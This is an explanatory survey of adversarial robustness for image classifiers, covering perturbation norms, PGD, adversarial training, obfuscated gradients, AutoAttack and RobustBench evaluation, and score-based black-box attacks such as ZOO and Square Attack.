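# How well adversarial defences generalise across attacks, attacker access and models, and what they cost at inference time

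## Attacks, defences and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-studied cases are pictures. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an image-recognition network that may label a photograph "tiger cat" but label it "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. The two pictures often look identical to a person. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation, the procedure that searches for it an attack, and any measure meant to keep the model's answers correct despite it a defence.

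Some of this work aims at security, since a spammer gains when a filter lets a message through, and some is unrelated to malice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a deliberate search for the worst input can expose failures too rare for random testing. A million random trials, for example, have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion. In either case, how useful a defence is outside its first experiment depends on whether the protection extends to other attacks, attackers and models, and on how much computation it adds to each prediction.

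### Perturbation sets and norms

CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a second list of 3,072 numbers, added to the first. The perturbation set contains every perturbation that the attacker may use on a given image.

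Some limit is necessary. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, remark, an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, and no classifier could recover the label. The usual limit is a bound on a norm, a single number for the size of the whole perturbation. Three norms recur in the literature, and they rank the same perturbations very differently:

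| Norm | How it is computed from the 3,072 changes | Every value moved by 8/255 | One value moved from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | the largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1 |
| $\ell_1$ | the sum of the sizes of all changes | 96.4 | 1 |

The most common bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, but each by at most eight levels, which is a faint change. An $\ell_1$ bound of 10 would instead allow a drastic change to one value but not an eight-level change to all of them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. The $\ell_2$ bound lets the attacker change one value by half its range,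 or all of them by about 2.3 levels.

Researchers choose these budgets so that the true label stays the same throughout the set. Real attackers can exceed them, and Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited picture of actual threats. They justify the practice by arguing that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. They also ask researchers to state a threat model for every defence, covering what the attacker wants, what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as a malware detector classifying a malicious program as harmless.

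### From adversarial risk to robust accuracy

Training a classifier ordinarily means choosing parameters $\theta$ that make its average loss small. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label $y$. Adversarial risk puts an attacker inside that average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

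The formula averages, over images $x$ with labels $y$ drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the largest loss that any perturbation $\delta$ in the permitted set $\Delta$ can cause. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the maximum for an image is 1 whenever at least one permitted perturbation causes an error. The average is then the share of images that an ideal attacker could make the model misclassify, and robust accuracy is one minus that share.

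For example, if a model correctly labels 95 of 100 test images without an attack, its clean accuracy is 95%. If it still labels 60 correctly when an attacker targets each image, its robust accuracy is 60% and its adversarial risk is 0.40. Of the 40 images it gets wrong under attack, it had already mislabelled five, and the attack overturned correct answers on the other 35. If the attack's success rate counts only images the model originally labelled correctly, it is 35 in 95, or about 37%.

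Strictly, the experiment has shown only that robust accuracy is *at most* 60%. *PRBench* (2025) writes the measured quantity as

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big],$$

a plain count over $M$ test images, in which $\delta_i$ is whatever perturbation the attack came up with for image $i$. The maximum over the whole set has disappeared from the formula, and a search result stands in its place. Nobody can avoid the substitution for networks of useful size, because computing the exact value for norm-bounded sets is NP-hard even with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note in the RobustBench paper. Attacks therefore supply an upper bound, and mathematical certificates, where they exist, a lower one.

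A score at one perturbation budget measures robustness only at that budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends measuring how accuracy falls as the budget grows, since two models with equal scores at 8/255 may differ at 4/255 or 16/255.

### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that colour value increases slightly. For an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, the attack runs as follows.

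1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within 8/255 of it.
2. Run the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient.
3. Move each value by 2/255, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, often between 7 and 100.

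In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $\alpha$ for the step size,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big).$$

Suppose a value is 100 on the brightness scale and the random start moves it to 97. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, but the projection limits it to 108. Projected gradient descent increases the loss by descending on its negative. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of the full 8/255.

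PGD can fail to find existing adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and to the loss it usually maximises, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. They propose AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test.

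### Adversarial training

If PGD can find damaging inputs, a developer can train on them. Mądry and colleagues set this up as two nested problems, a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with their perturbed versions, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those images. The developer then runs new attacks on the updated network for the next batch. By Danskin's theorem, for smooth functions, the gradient at the attacker's best point is a valid direction for improving the outer problem. Neural networks of this kind are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem motivates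 the method but the evidence for it has to be experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that a gradient-based attacker would rarely do much better.

Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on seven-step PGD at 8/255, labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. AutoAttack later reduced the published version's accuracy to 44.04%. The robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares score between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack at the same bound, with clean accuracy from 82% to 94%. The earlier RobustBench paper showed a leading entry at 66.56%, which still fails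 on a third of the images.

The developer does most of the extra computation during training. Seven PGD steps add seven forward and backward passes to every update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation by a simple count of passes. The finished network runs as fast as any other network of its size, but it may have to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification needed much larger networks than clean classification, and a larger network uses more computation for every prediction.

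### What the attacker knows

PGD needs gradients, which require the model's parameters. A white-box attacker has these parameters and full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming this much access with the long-standing cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. The attack should also be adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model.

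A black-box attacker has no access to the model's parameters, and *BlackboxBench* (2023) classifies black-box attacks by the information the attacker can use instead. If the model returns scores, such as a probability for each class, the attacker can make small changes to the input and use the resulting changes in the scores to estimate a direction for the attack. If the model returns only a label, the attacker has less information, but Brendel and colleagues showed that an attack can still succeed. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, typically random noise, and takes small random steps towards the original photograph, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. An attacker who does not want to query the target repeatedly can train or borrow a surrogate model, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the result in the hope that it also fools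 the target.

### Where the defence does its work

An adversarially trained network is a static defence, meaning its parameters and computation are fixed once training ends. A test-time defence performs extra computation on each input. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) divide these defences into purification, which alters the input to remove a perturbation before a fixed classifier processes it, and model adaptation, which adjusts the classifier's parameters or internal activations for each input. Both usually involve an iterative procedure and often a second network.

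Inference cost is the computation needed for one prediction, conveniently expressed as a multiple of what the same prediction needs without the defence. For test-time defences, this multiple can reach the hundreds. Latency, the time from an input's arrival to the answer, need not rise in proportion if the extra computation runs in parallel. For example, ten copies of a network running in parallel use ten times the computation of one but may answer almost as quickly. Gradient steps have to run in sequence because each needs the result of the previous one, so a defence that takes ten steps adds the time of all ten to the latency.

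Whether a defence is static or test-time also affects how its robustness is measured. RobustBench excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop at inference, as well as randomised ones and those whose gradients are zero, because standard attacks tend to fail on them for reasons unrelated to robustness. Its leaderboard is therefore of little use for judging the defences that use the most computation at inference.

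### Four things that "generalise" can mean

The claim that a defence generalises may refer to a different search method, perturbation set, level of attacker access or model. Evidence for one kind of generalisation is often not evidence for the others.

Changing an attack's search method can lower measured robust accuracy even when the perturbation set stays the same. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic predictions, using the original papers' perturbation bounds. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy when an improved version of PGD maximised the usual loss, but 0.00% when it maximised a different one.

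Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under the worst perturbations in the allowed set, so it doesn't depend on which attack is used to test it. If a model withstands one attack but fails under another that searches the same set, the first attack missed damaging perturbations that were already there. Suppose two attacks on the same 100 images each leave 60 classified correctly, but not the same 60. Only 50 images might survive both attacks, and 50% would then be the better estimate of robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) use the term "obscurity" for the gap between true adversarial risk and the risk measured by a particular attack. A defence can lower the measured risk by increasing obscurity, and the reported results will look the same as if the model had become more robust. This can happen even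 when researchers try to break their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

Changing the perturbation set changes the inputs over which the maximum is taken, so the true robust accuracy can change too. A network may have a true robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, but its accuracy may fall sharply when an attacker rotates the image or changes a handful of pixels. Carlini and colleagues consider such a result useful to know but don't count it as a break of the defence, because its creators never claimed it would resist rotations. It is still a real limitation, and training against one type of change can even weaken a model against another.

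Any perturbation that a black-box attacker might find is also available to a white-box attacker, so true white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 64.2% against seven-step PGD examples made on an independently trained copy of itself, but 50.0% when the same attack used the network's own gradients. If a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than white-box attacks do, the white-box test has overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein's evaluation includes a model that kept at least 32% accuracy under each of the three gradient-based attacks but only 20.44% under the black-box random search. This is a symptom of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

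Finally, a defence may have to work on another model, either because someone repeats its training recipe on a new network or attaches a ready-made component to one. Mądry and colleagues' recipe gave 89.3% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) under a bound of 0.3, and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under a bound of 8/255. The tasks and bounds differ, and neither result can be predicted from the other. The recipe could also fail within a single task. Some of their small networks learned to classify well under ordinary training but assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD.

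## White-box attackers and hidden gradients

Researchers usually test a defence against a white-box attacker first, because white-box robustness implies black-box robustness. The implication rests on four premises.

1. An attacker who has the model's parameters can carry out any black-box strategy. The attacker can query a private copy for scores or labels, or leave the copy alone and build the perturbation on a surrogate model.
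2. Both attackers choose from the same perturbation set and want the same outcome.
3. The white-box attacker has at least as many tries and at least as much computation.
4. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands the best attack open to that attacker.

Write $B$ for the collection of black-box strategies and $W$ for the white-box ones, so that $B\subseteq W$. For any image, the worst outcome over $W$ is at least as bad as the worst outcome over $B$. Averaging over images gives

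$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a\in W}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x))=y\big]\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a\in B}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x))=y\big]\Big],$$

with true white-box robust accuracy on the left and true black-box robust accuracy on the right.

A defence can appear more accurate under a white-box attack than under a transfer attack, because researchers run only a few attacks. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-evaluates, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with perturbations of up to about 8/255. Adversarial examples made on a different, adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have submitted those same images, so the true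 white-box accuracy was at most 67%, and the white-box attack had missed damaging perturbations for at least 13% of the test images. A better white-box attack later reduced accuracy to 30%.

The check works in only one direction, because both attacks may be weak even when the white-box attack beats the black-box one. It is especially lenient when the black-box attack relies on a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues note that the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of robustness below roughly 50%.

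Real attackers often lack the model's parameters, so low white-box accuracy doesn't mean that an outsider with a few hundred queries could do the same damage. White-box accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker with the same perturbation set, and accuracy against a particular outsider may be much higher.

### Randomised defences and secret seeds

A randomised defence draws secret random numbers for each prediction, for instance to decide how to resize an image. In the usual white-box threat model, the attacker knows the distribution of these numbers but not their values. An attacker without white-box access doesn't know the values either, so the white-box attacker still knows at least as much, as long as the defence draws new numbers for every input.

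An offline white-box attacker may do worse than a black-box attacker if the operator of a randomised defence draws the random numbers once and reuses them. The black-box attacker queries the live system and can adapt to answers that depend on the actual draw. The offline attacker has the parameters but knows only what a typical draw looks like. Letting the white-box attacker query the live system too removes this disadvantage. A threat model for a randomised defence therefore has to state separately what the attacker knows about the randomness and whether the attacker can send queries.

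Randomness also complicates the fourth premise, since a model may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised classifier mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time when given the same image repeatedly. At 5% per try, with independent draws, an attacker who resubmits an unaltered image has an even chance of at least one error within 14 tries and a 90% chance within 45. The operator can make the answers more consistent by averaging over more draws, but this takes more compute at inference. Robust accuracy for such a model is well defined only if the number of tries is stated. *Obfuscated Gradients* also applied a strict rule in its tests of two randomised defences, counting an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

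### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Gradient masking can arise by accident during training. *Obfuscated Gradients* uses its title term for masking that results from the defence's design, and describes three causes.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A defence produces them when it includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or arithmetic so unstable that the computed derivative is meaningless.
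- Stochastic gradients come from randomised defences. The gradient for one random draw may point in a direction that doesn't help the attacker on the next.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long loops, in which the output of one computation is the input of the next. The gradient is then a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than a thousand-trillionth, and fifty factors of 1.5 to more than 600 million.

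The paper proposes reparameterisation for attacking defences that run a loop, such as a defence $g$ that repeatedly adjusts an image until it looks like typical training data. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and then searches over $z$ without having to differentiate through the loop.

### A rounding step, worked through

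For example, a classifier might take two brightness values and output "cat" unless the second is larger. A developer adds a defence that rounds both values to the nearest ten, with halves rounded down. The score is the first rounded value minus the second. The original image has the values 126 and 118, which round to 130 and 120, so the score is 10 and the output is "cat". The attacker may change each value by up to eight levels.

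Ordinary PGD makes no progress. A tiny change to 126 still rounds to 130, so the derivative is zero, as it is at 118. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so the input doesn't change. A random start may put the input on a different plateau, but the gradient is zero there too. A test that uses only this attack could show perfect robustness.

The adversarial example still exists at 118 and 126, which round to 120 and 130, giving a score of −10 and the answer "dog". An attacker can find it with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence, including rounding, in the forward pass, but in the backward pass treats rounding as if it left its input unchanged, with a derivative of 1. The approximate gradient of the score is then +1 for the first value and −1 for the second, so to reduce the score, each step lowers the first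 value by two levels and raises the second by two.

| Step | Values | After rounding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126, 118 | 130, 120 | 10 | cat |
| 1 | 124, 120 | 120, 120 | 0 | cat |
| 2 | 122, 122 | 120, 120 | 0 | cat |
| 3 | 120, 124 | 120, 120 | 0 | cat |
| 4 | 118, 126 | 120, 130 | −10 | dog |

An attacker who dropped the rounding on both the forward and backward passes would have stopped at step 3, where the raw values already favour "dog" but the defended model still answers "cat". *Obfuscated Gradients* reports the same problem on real networks, where using the approximation on both passes either fails completely or is many times less effective than using it on the backward pass alone.

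An attacker can also use finite differences instead of derivatives. Moving the first value up four levels gives a score that differs by 10 from the score after moving it down four levels, which is enough to show which direction helps the attack. This is why a black-box attack can beat a gradient attack on this kind of defence.

Rounding made this toy model slightly more robust, raising the change an attacker needs from five levels to eight. Testing with PGD would have made that modest gain look like complete protection. On CIFAR-10, thermometer encoding without adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 50% at about 8/255, and BPDA reduced it to 0%. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 30%, still below the 47% that the paper measured for Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no encoding. The developers of the encoding had trained against an attack that couldn't find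 the worst perturbations, so their network never learned to resist them.

### Averaging over the randomness

Expectation over transformation, or EoT, is the corresponding answer to stochastic gradients. If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to the input, the attacker maximises the average loss over many draws, using

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y).$$

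The attacker makes $k$ fresh draws at every step, computes a gradient for each and moves along their average. With $k=10$, an attack takes ten times as much computation.

One defence rescaled each ImageNet photograph to a random size between 299 and 331 pixels and padded it at random. Its developers considered a strong attack over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. They reported 32.8% accuracy under their best attack. EoT reduced this to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten random trials. Another defence switched off random parts of the network. Averaging over ten random draws at each attack step reduced its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of about 8/255. In both cases the attacker knew the distribution of the random choices and did not need to know the values drawn.

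EoT helps only if the attacker optimises the right objective. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector that adds random noise to an input and rejects it if the model's scores shift too much. Its developers had tried attacking it using PGD with EoT, but the attack rarely succeeded. PGD pushes the model towards extreme confidence in the wrong class, which the detector also picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the image the same scores as an ordinary image from another class, and averaged that objective over the noise. The classifier was wrong every time and the detector caught none of the attacks. The most elaborate version of this defence ran the network on thousands of noisy copies of the input for each prediction.

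### Adaptive attacks as a standard of evidence

*Obfuscated Gradients* tested nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, and none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks completely circumvented six of these and partly circumvented the seventh, a purification method for handwritten digits that kept 55% accuracy. The other two defences, which showed no sign of obfuscation, were forms of adversarial training.

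The paper also lists symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss;
- a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

A defence can pass all these tests and still fail, so developers also have to try adaptive attacks, which are designed to break that particular defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences came with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The table gives results for some of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. All the results are for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 0.01 for the diverse ensemble and about 8/255 for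 the others.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after re-evaluation | What the stronger attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | averaged gradients over 20,000 nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | removed an unstable final step and targeted each wrong class |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | took larger steps and more of them, then switched method |
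| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | combined BPDA with 40 random draws per step |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | included the defence's random mixing in the gradient |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | targeted each wrong class in turn |

Existing attacks were enough to break some of these defences. The diverse ensemble is a set of networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, and its developers had tested it with a ten-step attack. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps reduced it further, to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and repeating the attack three times from new starting points reduced it to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original reduced accuracy to zero.

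Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses one detector per class, to survive their attacks. The developers' own attack raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes, but this may not change the answer, because the score for the true class may rise too. The stronger attack picked one wrong class at a time and pushed its detector's score above the others.

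A weak evaluation made mixup inference look much more effective than it was. The defence blends each input separately with 15 other images, runs the network on all 15 blends and averages the results, which takes fifteen times the computation. The original evaluation reported a gain of almost 15 percentage points over the undefended network's 42.5% accuracy under attack. Re-evaluation cut the gain to 1.4 points, and Tramèr and colleagues thought that further attack steps would probably reduce it again. Later re-evaluations of other test-time defences, including diffusion purification, found similar problems.

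Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each must be designed around the particular defence. This makes them an awkward standard, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and developers have little incentive to break their own defences. Even the 37% accuracy for asymmetrical adversarial training is an upper bound on its robustness, though they considered it close to the truth because the defence was simple and because 200 steps with ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. Such evidence is considerably stronger than a list of standard attacks that failed.

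### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and results from different experts are hard to compare. RobustBench therefore relies on AutoAttack, a fixed test that anyone can run. Croce and colleagues describe its four attacks, which run in sequence, each only on the images that survived the ones before it. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. The first maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the second maximises the difference of logits ratio, which depends on the gap between the scores of the correct class and its nearest rival. This ratio stays the same if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant, so it still gives a usable direction when a model is almost certain of its answer and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to a hundred-thousandth or less. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation and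 aims at a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's scores, so it helps check whether gradient masking made the other three fail.

RobustBench applies this test at fixed bounds to models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The $\ell_\infty$ bound for ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR value. The leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, and flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. A separate ranking covers common corruptions, meaning image damage that can occur naturally. It reports average accuracy with no attacker involved, so it doesn't measure worst-case robustness.

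The leaderboard's exclusions follow from the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Attacking models whose gradients are mostly zero requires BPDA, and the right approximation differs from one defence to the next. Randomised models make gradient estimates and query results noisy. Models with an optimisation loop make the backward pass very difficult or very computationally intensive. Croce and colleagues accept that excluding these defences biases the leaderboard, and say they will lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests appear. They also acknowledge that randomisation can improve robustness and support certificates.

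### Masking in ordinary adversarial training

The entry rules assume that one can spot a risky defence from its design. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, has none of the excluded features. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second is the largest divergence a perturbation can cause between the model's outputs for the clean and perturbed images, weighted by $\beta$.

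Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. In a normal run, accuracy was 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another seed produced a model with 28.7% accuracy under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced the second model's accuracy to 12.2%, far below the PGD figure, so by the inclusion argument PGD had missed many adversarial examples. Choosing between the two models by PGD accuracy would have favoured the one with about half the AutoAttack accuracy.

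They counted a run as unstable when PGD accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

| Weight $\beta$ | Batch of 128 images | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The problem is therefore common at low $\beta$ and rare at $\beta=6$. It also depends on the data, since on CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one of six runs was unstable at $\beta=1$ and none at 3 or 6. Most of the experiments held the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues lowered it in stages, all three runs at $\beta=1$ still failed, but none of the three at $\beta=3$ did. These results mean that PGD alone is not enough to check TRADES, but they don't discredit the method in general.

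They attribute this to the second term. The attack in the inner maximisation searches for perturbations that drive the clean and perturbed outputs apart, while training pulls the outputs together. Training can succeed by making the model stable, or by making the loss so jagged that the gradient attack no longer finds such perturbations. In unstable runs, the model sometimes classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, a sign that the attack had stopped working.

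Li and colleagues detect the change with the first-order stationary condition, which uses the gradient at the attack's end point to estimate how much further the attack could have raised the loss within the perturbation set. A value near zero means the attack has converged. When the value rises above a threshold, they add random noise to the first ten batches of the next training round, which pushes the model out of the jagged region. On seeds where training had gone wrong, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs. The repair happens during training, so it adds no overhead at inference.

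### Where a fixed test falls short

AutoAttack exposed the masking in TRADES, but it missed a problem near the top of its own leaderboard, RobustBench. In an April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking, the first entry is a 94-layer network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The second entry is the same network with MeanSparse, an added component that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features.

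| Model | AutoAttack accuracy | Lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to add 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. When the attacker combines the improved versions of PGD with BPDA, the modified network scores 0.6 points below the original. The result also reverses on CIFAR-100, from an apparent gain of 2.1 points to a loss of 0.4. RobustBench doesn't flag either AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable. These differences are much smaller than the collapses of 2018 and 2020, but large enough to change the order of the top-ranked models.

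*Adversarial Frontiers* criticises AutoAttack for different reasons. The user cannot tell how close its result is to the worst case, and cannot adjust how much computation it uses. The paper builds ensembles from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If one attack fools the model on an image with a change of 0.027 and another with 0.021, the ensemble's result is 0.021. The image then counts as robust at 5/255 and as broken at 6/255, so one run gives accuracy at every perturbation budget. The smallest values found by a large pool of attacks form what the paper calls the attack frontier. A greedy procedure then divides a fixed number of forward and backward passes among the attacks to get as close to the frontier as possible.

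The ensembles were also tested on 13 defences not used to build them. In the $\ell_2$ norm, they matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of these with 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In $\ell_\infty$, they did so on at most ten. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, changing the $\ell_2$ bound moved 17 defences by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

The frontier's accuracy depends on which attacks are in the pool. Most minimum-norm attacks follow gradients, so a defence that masks gradients could defeat many of them at once. The ensemble would then look close to optimal while still missing adversarial examples. MeanSparse lost its apparent advantage only after someone wrote a backward pass specifically for that component.

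## Black-box attackers, with queries or a substitute model

An attacker needs the network's parameters to write a backward pass for a component such as MeanSparse. An attacker who can use the model only through a website or an app has to work from its scores, its labels alone or a substitute model.

### Searching with scores

An attacker who sees the scores can estimate the gradient with finite differences. For each input value, the attacker queries the model once with the value raised by a small amount $h$ and once with it lowered by $h$:

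$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is all zeros except for a one in position $i$. Each input value takes two queries, so estimating one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, takes 6,144 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would need 122,880 queries per image. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a figure of 536,406 queries per gradient for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 268,203 input values, which would take about an hour and a half at ten milliseconds per query. The ZOO attack therefore estimates and updates only a few values at a time, starting with the pixels that seem to matter most.

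*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. The attack tracks the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and succeeds when this difference falls below zero. For an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $\epsilon$, it works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour in each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
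2. Choose a square at a random position and, for each colour, pick a random sign. Set the perturbation inside the square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ accordingly.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if the tracked number fell, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller on a fixed schedule.

On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the first squares each cover 5% of the area, so they are about 50 pixels wide. Every pixel value, except those near black or white, stays at the edge of its permitted range, so the attack wastes no queries on small changes.

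The shape matters because most image networks apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels. A 6-by-6 square of changed pixels completely covers a 3-by-3 filter in 16 positions, a 3-by-12 strip does so in only ten, and 36 scattered pixels may not do so at all. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, with a bound of 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, and changing squares with one sign per colour took 73. Both versions fooled the undefended network on every image tested. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the random stripes alone were usually enough.

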